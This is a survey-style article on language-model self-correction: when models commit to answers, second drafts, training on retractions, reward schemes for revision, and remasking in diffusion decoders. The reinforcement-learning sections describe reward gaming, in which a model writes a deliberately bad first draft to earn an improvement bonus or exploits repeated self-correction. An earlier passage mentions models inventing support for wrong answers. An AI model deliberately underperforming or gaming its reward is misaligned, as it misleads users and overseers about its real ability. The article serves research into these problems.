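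The researchers dropped every problem that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every one on which reasoning raised its confidence only a little, so these answers were not fixed before the writing began. They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math. When they changed half the numbers before the jump and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in only 27% of runs. When they left the early part intact and changed half the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 72%. The second test favoured a higher rate, because the model could still read the intact early working. Even so, the altered numbers changed the answer in 28% of those runs, so the text after the jump affects the answer more than the researchers' term for it, "epiphenomenal", implies.

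Much of that later text questions the answer or works through it again, but this apparent checking hardly ever changed the answer. This is partly because of how the method defines commitment. If a check overturns a confident answer, confidence in the new answer jumps at that point, and the method would tend to place the commitment there. Such reversals do occur earlier in the text. In a good proportion of gpt-oss-20b's solutions to math problems, the model would have given a different answer with fairly high confidence if stopped partway. Those solutions were more than twice as long as the rest. However, the model may never have written down the earlier answer, so dropping it isn't necessarily a retraction.

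In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the model's final choice on multiple-choice questions and compared them with another language model that read only the text. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict R1's answer long before the text reader could. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text reader improved at almost the same pace, which suggests that R1 was working out the answer as it wrote.

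Backtracking, sudden realizations and second thoughts were about half as frequent, per step, in the responses where the probe was confident throughout. A phrase like "wait" therefore gives some information about whether the answer is still open, although the researchers found that such phrases did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. In one response, the probe's confidence in an answer based on the rules of Python 2 had reached 90%. At step 38, the model considered that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. So a model can drop a wrong answer even after the probe indicates that it is close to certain.

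### Commitment in an agent, and what can still change it

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked when gpt-oss-20b committed to each move as it navigated a small grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. The model reasoned before each move. Across 1,276 moves, its preferred move switched six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, it typically did so about 500 tokens after its preference had settled.

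These researchers describe the process as gradual, while Scalena and colleagues found a sudden jump in the same model. The two studies used different tasks and selection rules. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems on which reasoning made a large difference.

The agent's commitment was also reversible. The researchers stopped the reasoning at various points and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second choice. If the probability was 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in fewer than 10% of cases. In another test, they gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from a different one. It mostly followed the reasoning, even though the grid had previously led it to a different move.

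Changing the agent's internal activity had much less effect. A push along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Copying all the activity at the last dozen reasoning tokens from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work better, and the planted-error experiments found an internal direction that made small models correct themselves more often. But the written text influenced this reasoning model's next move far more than the edited internal state did. That fits the failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B, and it is the clearest sign here that written tokens can cause a commitment.

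### Correct answers settle early too

None of these measurements shows that a model is rationalizing an error. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answer simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, by writing a few lines and then a verdict. At every token, they calculated the probability of each verdict. They counted the preference as settled once the eventual verdict had at least 88% of the verdicts' total probability and stayed ahead from then on.

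In three versions of the task, with 96 problems each, the preference settled 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict appeared. Every verdict was correct, so there was no error to rationalize. A person who has just added up the numbers also knows the verdict before writing it down. In a fourth version, which asked the model to compare two sums, 84% of the verdicts were correct and the average lead was 31 tokens. Eight wrong verdicts also settled early, but only 19 tokens ahead on average. In that very small sample, earlier commitment was associated with correct verdicts.

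Knowing when a model commits to an answer shows at most whether its stated reasons came too late to produce that answer, which is only one part of rationalizing an error. The studies of reasoning models mostly measure when a model starts to prefer its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Cox and colleagues found models inventing support for wrong answers, but the researchers had pushed the models towards those answers.

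### Returning to the question after a push off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that language models occasionally recovered from an error while its cause was still active. They asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering the models' activations towards an unrelated concept at every token. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and switched to probability, apart from a stray mention of optics.

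Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and about half of the restarts improved the answer, for a success rate of 3.8% across all responses. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. In 7,892 responses without steering, no model restarted. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any silent returns to the subject.

The researchers also identified 26 internal features, patterns of activity that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic text. In episodes with a restart, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in ordinary responses, and their activity began to change before the restart appeared in the text. Switching them off cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas switching off random features did not reduce successful restarts. The features therefore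 contribute to recovery, but most restarts still happened when they were switched off.

A further test suggests that the written text itself triggers the restart. When the researchers copied the off-topic openings into a fresh run without steering, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than under steering, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. Writing a correction also helped the steered model stay on topic. Its later text scored 54.5 for relevance after a correction, compared with 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text of the same length and 8.7 with neither. Text a model has already written can therefore help it leave an error as well as build on one.

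Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track when going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Most responses still contained no explicit restart, even though a passage about sitting and standing is obviously out of place in an answer about probability. When a model wrongly names Yangon as the capital of Myanmar, the text that follows contains much less evidence of the mistake, because Yangon is a city in the right country.

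## Second drafts and training to retract, with the writing order unchanged

A left-to-right model writing a second draft can leave out the mistakes in its first. So if models kept their mistakes mainly because they can't erase text, asking for a second draft should solve much of the problem.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite it. The cycle repeats up to four times, or until the feedback contains nothing more to fix. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The feedback is that this is slow and that a formula gives the total directly, and the rewrite uses the formula.

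Across seven tasks, the loop raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average. The gains were large on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as making a reply more engaging, but only 0 to 0.2 points on school math. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own math solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points, so the models could repair some errors they had missed.

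Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that second drafts could lower accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when a change affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. A tendency to stick with first answers can't explain these losses. The models couldn't tell which answers needed changing, and being asked to look for problems pushed them to find some.

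Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revising once the answer was right, so revision could never spoil a right one. Others had started from a weak prompt. One *Self-Refine* task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words. When Huang and colleagues used the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

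### What newer models gain from a second draft

Newer models gain more from a second draft, especially where they can check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview on some of the tasks. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. All five models improved on this task, and the second draft removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as percentages of all questions.

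| Task | First draft right | Second draft right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8 | 31.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |

On the expert questions, Haiku's second answer was right for 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong. That looks more like guessing again than correcting. The other models kept a larger share of their right first answers, between 37% and 73%. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether separate attempts using the same extra computation would have helped as much. Huang and colleagues had made a similar comparison for debates between copies of GPT-3.5. With nine responses each, a majority vote among separate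 attempts got 88.2% of school math problems right and a debate got 83.0%.

How well models revise also depends on the answer format. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form and asked for up to five revisions. Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two, after which new mistakes often cancelled the gains. With multiple choice, the models mostly kept right answers but seldom abandoned a wrong first choice. A fixed list of options doesn't always make a model stick to its choice, though. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Haiku changed its multiple-choice answers much more freely, perhaps because it had to write a critique first.

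A stronger model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong solutions to school math problems from three older models and asked each model to check its own. DeepSeek's chat model, which had solved 94% of the problems, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its 168 errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29% of its 148. Li's explanation is that weaker models make arithmetic mistakes, while stronger ones misunderstand the problem and repeat the misunderstanding when they reread it.

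The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 30 errors for DeepSeek, and the models themselves classified the errors as arithmetic or misunderstanding. Li also requested corrections only for wrong solutions, so the rates don't measure how many right solutions the same request would have made wrong. Claude 3 Haiku recognized just 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 29% of them, presumably by solving the problem from scratch.

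### Training on mistakes and retractions

If models rarely retract because their training data contains few retractions, adding some should help. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained models from scratch on word problems for which a program could generate mistakes and corrections.

The problems ask for a quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a school, that depends on other quantities. Each sentence of a solution names one quantity and computes it. The arithmetic is simple, so the usual mistake is to name a quantity before working out everything it depends on. Once the model has written the name, it has to invent a value or compute a wrong one.

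To make "retry" data, the program inserted false starts into correct solutions. Before each sentence, with a fixed probability, it added the opening of a sentence about a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed by a special token meaning "go back". It could do this several times in a row, so at a probability of 0.5 a solution had about as many false starts as real sentences. The false start stays in the text after the token, and the solution continues with a correct sentence, which makes this a very short retraction.

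Ye and colleagues first tried a method that deletes suspect sentences. They took a model trained only on correct solutions and applied a probe to its internal activity just after it had named a quantity. The probe detected about 60% of the model's mistakes. They suggest that the model has to consider every quantity before it names one, but can concentrate on a single quantity afterwards. Writing the mistake down may therefore make it easier to detect. When the probe flagged a sentence, a program deleted it and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution.

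The table compares the two methods on problems that need 23 operations. No training problem needed more than 15. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those given retry data trained on fewer problems.

| Training data | What happens after a mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | Nothing | 78.3% |
| Correct solutions only | Program deletes sentences the probe flags | 80.2% |
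| Correct solutions only | Program deletes every wrong sentence, up to 10 times | 87.8% |
| Correct solutions only | Program deletes every wrong sentence, up to 50 times | 90.3% |
| False starts at 0.05 | Model can retract | 78.8% |
| False starts at 0.2 | Model can retract | 88.3% |
| False starts at 0.5 | Model can retract | 94.5% |

In this test, a model that could only retract its mistakes beat one whose mistakes a program could erase, even when the program recognized every mistake. On the two families of longer problems, retraction and perfect deletion with 50 tries did about equally well. Deletion returns the model to the point where it went wrong, where it depends on a luckier random draw. This is some of the clearest evidence that the writing order need not be the main obstacle, though it comes from artificial problems with one kind of mistake. The test also didn't measure how well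 deletion would work in a model trained to use it.

The gain may not come only from practice at retracting. With false starts at a rate of 0.2, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Those few retractions could still account for a ten-point gain, but each false start in training also teaches the model which quantities aren't ready, which could improve its first choices. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from a cruder method that inserted a random later step as the "mistake", and they say it works because it discourages skipping steps.

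Ye and colleagues recommend including corrections from the beginning of training. When a model had already trained on correct solutions alone, adjusting a small set of added weights on retry data brought no significant improvement. Retraining all the weights worked, but took as much data as starting over. Tsui's fine-tuning on correction traces did help Llama 3.1 8B handle planted errors, but that model's earlier training text was not error-free.

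### Rewarding the second attempt

Models in use have to correct their own mistakes, which may differ from those in a fixed set of examples. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) show why this difference matters. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at competition math problems, then trained it to imitate successful revisions. In the table, "own revisions" are cases in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one, and "matched pairs" combine a wrong answer with a separately written right one.

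| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Own revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Own revisions, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Matched pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Matched pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

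Training mostly taught the model either to keep changing right answers or to change almost nothing. In a further test, the model got steadily better at correcting the fixed set of first attempts it had trained on, but worse at correcting new attempts of its own.

Reinforcement learning avoids the fixed examples, because the model writes both attempts and a checker scores them. But if the reward counted only improvement, the surest way to earn it would be to write a bad first draft on purpose. Kumar and colleagues start with a reward equal to the sum of the two scores. If each right answer is worth one point, a model that is right twice gets 2 points, while one that deliberately gets the first answer wrong gets at most 1.

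If training simply adds the rewards for both attempts, a model can write the best first answer it can and then repeat it. SCoRe, developed by Kumar and colleagues, therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. The model can gain little by improving or spoiling its first attempt, so it has to learn to correct its mistakes. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. The bonus brings back some of the incentive to start badly. If each correct answer earns one point, a bonus above one point would make "wrong, then right" worth more than "right, then right". A penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model works against this incentive.

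On the competition problems, the untrained model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt, while the model trained with SCoRe gained about 4.4. Much of that 15.6-point improvement came from no longer making answers worse.

In one SCoRe example, the problem is to find a remainder after division by 7. The first attempt reaches 192 and gives its remainder as 1. The user then suggests that there might be an error, and the second attempt gives the correct remainder, 3, without acknowledging that the first answer was wrong, because the reward depends only on the answers. SCoRe trains a model to replace a mistake when asked, which is different from training it to retract a mistake unprompted.

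Later methods train the model to check its answers as well as rewrite them. In *PAG* (2025), the model judges its own answer and revises it until it passes or the turns run out. *CoVerRL* (2026) needs no labelled answers, and *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to code that reproduces a chart. Other work moves the correction closer to the mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) begins with reinforcement learning on single steps and reports more robust correction than training that starts from scratch or from imitation.

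*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes that feedback on outcomes is what makes all this training work. But gaming the reward remains a concern. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes a method that scores individual steps, partly to stop models from exploiting repeated self-correction.

### Penalizing early confidence

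Another approach is to train models not to settle on an answer too soon. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut off each chain of thought and had the model answer immediately, as Scalena and colleagues did. They did this at eleven evenly spaced points, from start to end, and recorded the share of these answers that matched the model's eventual one. If that share rises gradually, the reasoning is probably contributing to the answer, but if it is high from the start, the answer was available before the reasoning.

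They reduce each curve to a rank correlation between position and confidence, and call the reasoning prematurely confident if the correlation is below 0.4. The correlation captures the curve's shape but not its height, so a model that wavers until the end can be grouped with one that was certain from the beginning.

OpenAI's o3-mini then checked each statement in the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models for flaws. On questions about everyday knowledge, prematurely confident reasoning had nearly three times as many flaws per answer as the rest (0.47 against 0.17). The ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3 on graduate-level science (2.78 against 2.50), legal reasoning (5.84 against 4.36) and multi-step puzzles (1.14 against 1.05). The difference on everyday questions persisted among correct answers, so it doesn't merely reflect wrong answers having worse reasoning.

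The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, but the paper's example casts some doubt on the checker. The question was which idea a man named James might *not* like. The model wrote that James would probably favour the "control model" option and chose "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but rejecting an option because James would like it is consistent with the question.

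Ordinary reinforcement learning can make premature confidence worse. Gai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At some points in training, the model had stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When the researchers told such a model to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, with 169 flaws in its reasoning. A model that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98, with 2 flaws.

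Their remedy adds a term to the training signal. At six points in each chain of thought, they measure the share of immediate answers that are *correct*, $c_1$ to $c_6$, and subtract

$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. If the share rises evenly from 0 to 1, $P$ is $-0.7\eta$, and subtracting it gives a bonus. If the model has the right answer at all six points, $P$ is zero. It is also zero if the model has the wrong answer at all six. The term therefore favours reasoning that moves from not having the right answer to having it. It adds no penalty for settling on a wrong answer at once and defending it to the end, beyond the reward the model already misses by being wrong.

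On a hard version of Countdown, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 61.1%, and the share of answers with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the improvement came from giving partial credit to failed attempts that had reached the right answer at some point. When the reward term applied only to attempts that ended correctly, accuracy still rose by 24 points.

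Gains elsewhere were smaller. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on an easier version of Countdown, by 3 to 6 points on science questions and by 2.9 points on hard math problems. The trained math model also became more likely to acknowledge a misleading hint that the researchers had put into the question. On one set of competition problems, the rate rose from 15.2% to 22.2%.

### Does reflection correct or confirm?

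A model can become more accurate after training without getting better at correcting itself, because it may make fewer mistakes in the first place. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

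The 2% understates the benefit of reflection, since most first answers were already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. So reflection removed about a fifth of the errors, or somewhat less if the program that detected first answers sometimes stopped the model too early.

The training experiments are a stronger challenge. The researchers made six versions of a set of reasoning traces, cut after the first through sixth answers, and trained two models on each version with the same number of tokens. Training on the longest version raised accuracy by 4.05 points over the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3. But every trace contained the right answer more than six times, so the extra text mostly confirmed earlier answers, and there is little reason to expect a model to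 learn correction from that.

Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one. Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when none of the traces included such a correction, and 5.3% of the time when all of them did. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 4.1% to 3.6%. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that models learn little about correcting their mistakes by imitating corrections.

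Reinforcement learning didn't much change the contribution of reflection in the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it. That contribution grew by 0.1 points in the smaller model and 0.3 in the larger, while first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points. Unlike SCoRe, this training didn't specifically reward progress between attempts.

But the method can't detect corrections that come before the first answer. If a model gets a multiplication wrong in the third line of its working, retracts it in the fourth and then reaches the right answer, Kang and colleagues count that as a correct first try. Ye and colleagues trained their models to make this kind of correction, so better first answers could partly result from more retractions.

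## How diffusion decoders revise earlier tokens

Standard masked diffusion decoders start from blanks and go over the same text many times, but they never change a token once they have filled it in, so they can't fix an early mistake on a later pass.

A diffusion decoder that fills two positions in the same pass can choose words that don't match. An example is the sentence "She sells shells by the shore", whose opening comes from *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025). Suppose each word is one token and the network gives equal probability to two possible openings, "She sells" and "They sell". "She" and "They" then have a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "sells" and "sell" have 0.5 each in the second. The decoder draws the two words independently, so half the time it produces a mismatch such as "She sell".

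| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ | _ |
| After pass 1 | She | sell | _ | _ | _ | _ |
| After pass 2 | She | sell | shells | _ | _ | shore |
| After pass 3 | She | sell | shells | by | the | shore |

On passes 2 and 3 the network reads "She sell", but the program uses the network's predictions only to fill the blanks, so the error stays. A left-to-right model would probably have avoided it, because it reads "She" before it chooses the verb.

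Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, compare masked diffusion to left-to-right generation with the order randomized, since each token is still final once it is generated. The word "remasking" in a model's description can be misleading. The open models LLaDA and Dream typically remask only tokens they predicted in the current pass and keep all tokens from earlier passes (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026, *NAVIRA*).

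### Blanking words at random

The simplest remedy is to turn some words back into blanks, whether or not anything is wrong with them. In ReMDM, the method of Wang and colleagues, a token $x$ that the decoder has already filled in follows this rule on each pass, where $m$ stands for a blank:

$$(1-\sigma_t)\,x + \sigma_t\,m.$$

The token stays with probability $1-\sigma_t$ and becomes a blank with probability $\sigma_t$. Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero gives the standard decoder.

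Suppose that after pass 2 the program blanks "sell". On the next pass the network reads "She _ shells _ _ shore" and very probably fills in "sells". Blanking "She" could also work, since "They sell shells" is also grammatical. If the program blanks "shells", the network will probably write it again, and the error remains. In the main text experiments $\sigma_t$ was at most 0.02, so a given word went back to a blank at most once every 50 passes on average. The method therefore needs many passes, but it doesn't need retraining. The decoder fills blanks slightly faster to make up for the new ones, which keeps the share of blanks at each stage the same as in training.

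The researchers generated web-style text with a small model and scored it with MAUVE, which compares a batch of generated texts with human ones and has a maximum of 1. The standard decoder scored 0.042 with 1,024 passes and 0.035 with 4,096, so extra passes did not help when no token could change. ReMDM scored 0.403 with 1,024 passes and 0.656 with 4,096. A left-to-right model with the same architecture scored 0.760.

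The gains were much smaller on tasks with right answers. With LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Countdown number puzzles rose from 45.2% to 46.1%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score rose from 27.1 to 29.5. This score is the answer's word overlap with correct answers minus its overlap with plausible wrong ones.

ReMDM blanks out words at random, so it also erases correct ones. When Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) tested it on LLaDA in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 45.7% to 43.9% on one benchmark and from 47.1% to 45.5% on another.

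### Learning which words to doubt

A decoder wastes less effort if it can tell which words are suspect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, train a model to give every visible token a score. Their method is called PRISM, and the score for the token $y_i$ in a text $y$ is

$$g_i(y) = P(x_i = y_i \mid y \text{ with position } i \text{ blank}).$$

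A token's score is the probability that a real text would have that token there, given all the other tokens. In "She sell shells", both "She" and "sell" should score low, because either could be the wrong word. The decoder blanks the lowest-scoring tokens and fills them in again on later passes.

For training, the researchers take a real text, blank out part of it and let the model fill in one or more of the blanks. The label $c$ is 1 if the model's word matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for that word is

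$$-c\log g_i - (1-c)\log(1-g_i).$$

This loss is lowest when the score equals the average label. The model fills the blank without access to the original word, so with one filled blank the average label is exactly the probability in the definition. Training also includes the ordinary loss for filling blanks, which preserves the model's ability to generate text.

Fine-tuning LLaDA this way took under 500 hours of GPU time. The scores come from the same pass as the predictions, so they require almost no extra computation. Fomenko and colleagues point out a drawback of using a single pass. When PRISM blanks "sell", it fills other blanks in the same step using predictions that were computed while "sell" was still in the text. Their version blanks the suspect words first and then runs the network again, which made the text more fluent but doubles the number of passes per step.

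A low score can also mean that a word is hard to guess. In "I _ to school", "school" scores low because many other places would fit. Kim and colleagues consider it harmless to blank such a word, since another would work as well. But Fomenko and colleagues found that PRISM kept returning to the same positions and that long runs lost variety as valid but unusual words disappeared. This could cause serious errors in factual writing, because the correct name of an obscure person is also hard to guess.

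Some early errors become visible only once more of the text exists. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes words that a model predicted when most of the text was blank and inserts them into a much fuller version of the same text. A small added network learns to spot the errors in this fuller text, while the generator stays unchanged. During generation, the program checks earlier words only every few passes, so that new context can build up.

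### A corrector mode

PRISM learns where the errors are and leaves the repair to the ordinary decoder. ProSeCo, the method of Schiff and colleagues, trains the network to make the repair itself. For each training text $x$, the network first sees a version $z$ with blanks and fills them all in. It then reads its own completed draft, $y$, and has to predict the original word at every position. Apart from a weight that depends on how many blanks $z$ had, the loss is

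$$-\sum_{i\ \text{blank}} \log p(x_i \mid z)\;-\;\sum_{\text{all } i} \log p(x_i \mid y).$$

The first sum is ordinary masked training, and the second teaches correction.

After pass 2 of the example, the program provisionally fills the last two blanks, which gives "She sell shells by the shore". The network reads this draft in corrector mode and predicts "sells" in the second position. The program copies that change into the real text, makes "by" and "the" blank again, and continues with better predictions for those blanks. It can repeat the correction several times before it moves on.

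The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA on the same data with ordinary training and with ProSeCo. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | ProSeCo training, correction off | ProSeCo training, correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 56.9 | 57.4 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 88.9 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
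| MATH (competition math) | 46.6 | 52.0 | 55.1 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the model kept most of its gain with correction switched off. Learning to repair its own drafts evidently made it better at filling blanks on the first try. Training on mistakes and corrections also seems to have improved first choices in left-to-right models. On the fourth benchmark, MBPP, nearly all of the 12-point gain came from correction during generation.

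Each training step needs two passes through the network, but giving the ordinary model twice as many steps didn't close the gap. During generation, correction can reduce the total number of passes, because the decoder can fill four to eight tokens at a time and then fix the extra mistakes this causes. With suitable settings, it was more accurate than an ordinary decoder filling one token at a time and used a quarter to half as many passes. The scores in the last column come from a slower setting with more correction.

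Schiff and colleagues also ran the corrector procedure on the model with ordinary training, which scores only predictions for the blanks, and the procedure failed to fix errors. Being able to overwrite tokens is therefore not enough for a model to correct its mistakes.

### Training on random words

Another way to teach a network to doubt visible words is to put wrong ones in its training texts. Von Rütte and colleagues call their version GIDD. At noise level $t$, each token of the original text $x$ becomes a draw from the mixture

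$$\alpha_t\,x + (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_t.$$

In masked diffusion, $\pi_t$ is always a blank. GIDD sometimes makes it a random word instead, so a training text might read "She banana shells _ the _". The network has to fill the blanks and detect that "banana" is wrong. This trains its predictions for visible words too, so a decoder can use them to change "sell" to "sells".

Repeatedly replacing bad tokens improved the quality of GIDD's text by up to 55%, measured by how well another language model could predict it. Wang and colleagues preferred a different metric, MAUVE, because they found that a text that just repeated the word "love" scored far better on predictability than human writing.

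*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) simplifies the scheme in a model called SCDD. GIDD's decoder sometimes blanks a word before replacing it, whereas SCDD always replaces the word directly, for example changing "sell" to "sells". This takes one pass instead of the two that remasking needs, which helps when the decoder makes few passes. The experiments used models about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

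LLaDA2.1, from the Chinese company Ant Group, applies the idea to models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. Its decoder uses two confidence thresholds (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *LLaDA2.1*). It fills a blank position with the network's top candidate when that candidate's probability exceeds $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, and it replaces an existing word with a different top candidate when that candidate's probability exceeds $\tau_{\text{edit}}$. With $\tau_{\text{edit}}$ at 0.5, the decoder changes "sell" to "sells" as soon as the network gives "sells" more than half the probability.

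Editing mainly made LLaDA faster. The previous version of the 100-billion-parameter model, which couldn't edit, averaged 72.4 across the benchmarks and produced 3.1 tokens per pass. With a low confidence threshold for filling blanks, LLaDA2.1 scored 72.3 at 5.9 tokens per pass, since it could correct early mistakes later. With a higher threshold, it scored 73.5 at 3.6 tokens per pass.

In the basic setting, LLaDA2.1 can edit only the block of text it is working on. When it was also allowed to edit earlier blocks, the fast setting's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.7 to 72.7, while its speed fell from 5.8 to 5.1 tokens per pass. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, where the score rose from 63.3% to 70.0%, a difference of two problems.

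### Why blank a suspect word instead of replacing it

SCDD and LLaDA2.1 overwrite suspect words because it is quicker. Yao (2026) argues in *Targeted Remasking* that blanking them is better, using the example "I went to _ and visited the _ Tower". Yao put different words in the first gap and recorded what LLaDA2.1's smaller model predicted for the second.

| First gap | Top prediction for the second gap | Probability |
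|---|---|---|
| France | Eiffel | 0.97 |
| (blank) | Eiffel | 0.82 |
| banana | Eiffel | 0.33 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.91 |

If the text is about a trip to France, "Japan" does much more harm than a blank because it makes the model confident in a second error, "Tokyo", which then makes the model more confident in "Japan". A decoder that overwrites tokens risks starting this loop whenever its replacement is wrong, while a blank removes the misleading word until the surrounding text is clearer. The "banana" row also suggests a weakness in training on random words. LLaDA2.1 learned to edit mostly from mistakes like "banana", but real mistakes tend to fit the sentence, as "Japan" does.

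Overwriting also requires a replacement with a high enough probability. In "He felt very purple", the model gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, which in effect marked it as an error. But the best alternatives, "sad" at 0.12 and "happy" at 0.11, were below the threshold of 0.5, so "purple" stayed. Yao's rule instead blanks a word whenever the word's probability is too low, whether or not there is a good alternative.

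A follow-up, Yao's *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), separates how a decoder picks suspect words from what it does with them. The table shows results for the same model on 1,319 school math problems. A left-to-right model needs one pass per token.

| Which words count as suspect | Action | Accuracy | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.6% | 0.28 |
| Those with a confident alternative | Overwrite | 89.5% | 0.26 |
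| Those with a confident alternative | Blank | 89.8% | 0.27 |
| Those with low probability | Overwrite | 89.4% | 0.26 |
| Those with low probability | Blank | 91.1% | 0.58 |
| A random selection | Blank | 91.3% | 2.88 |

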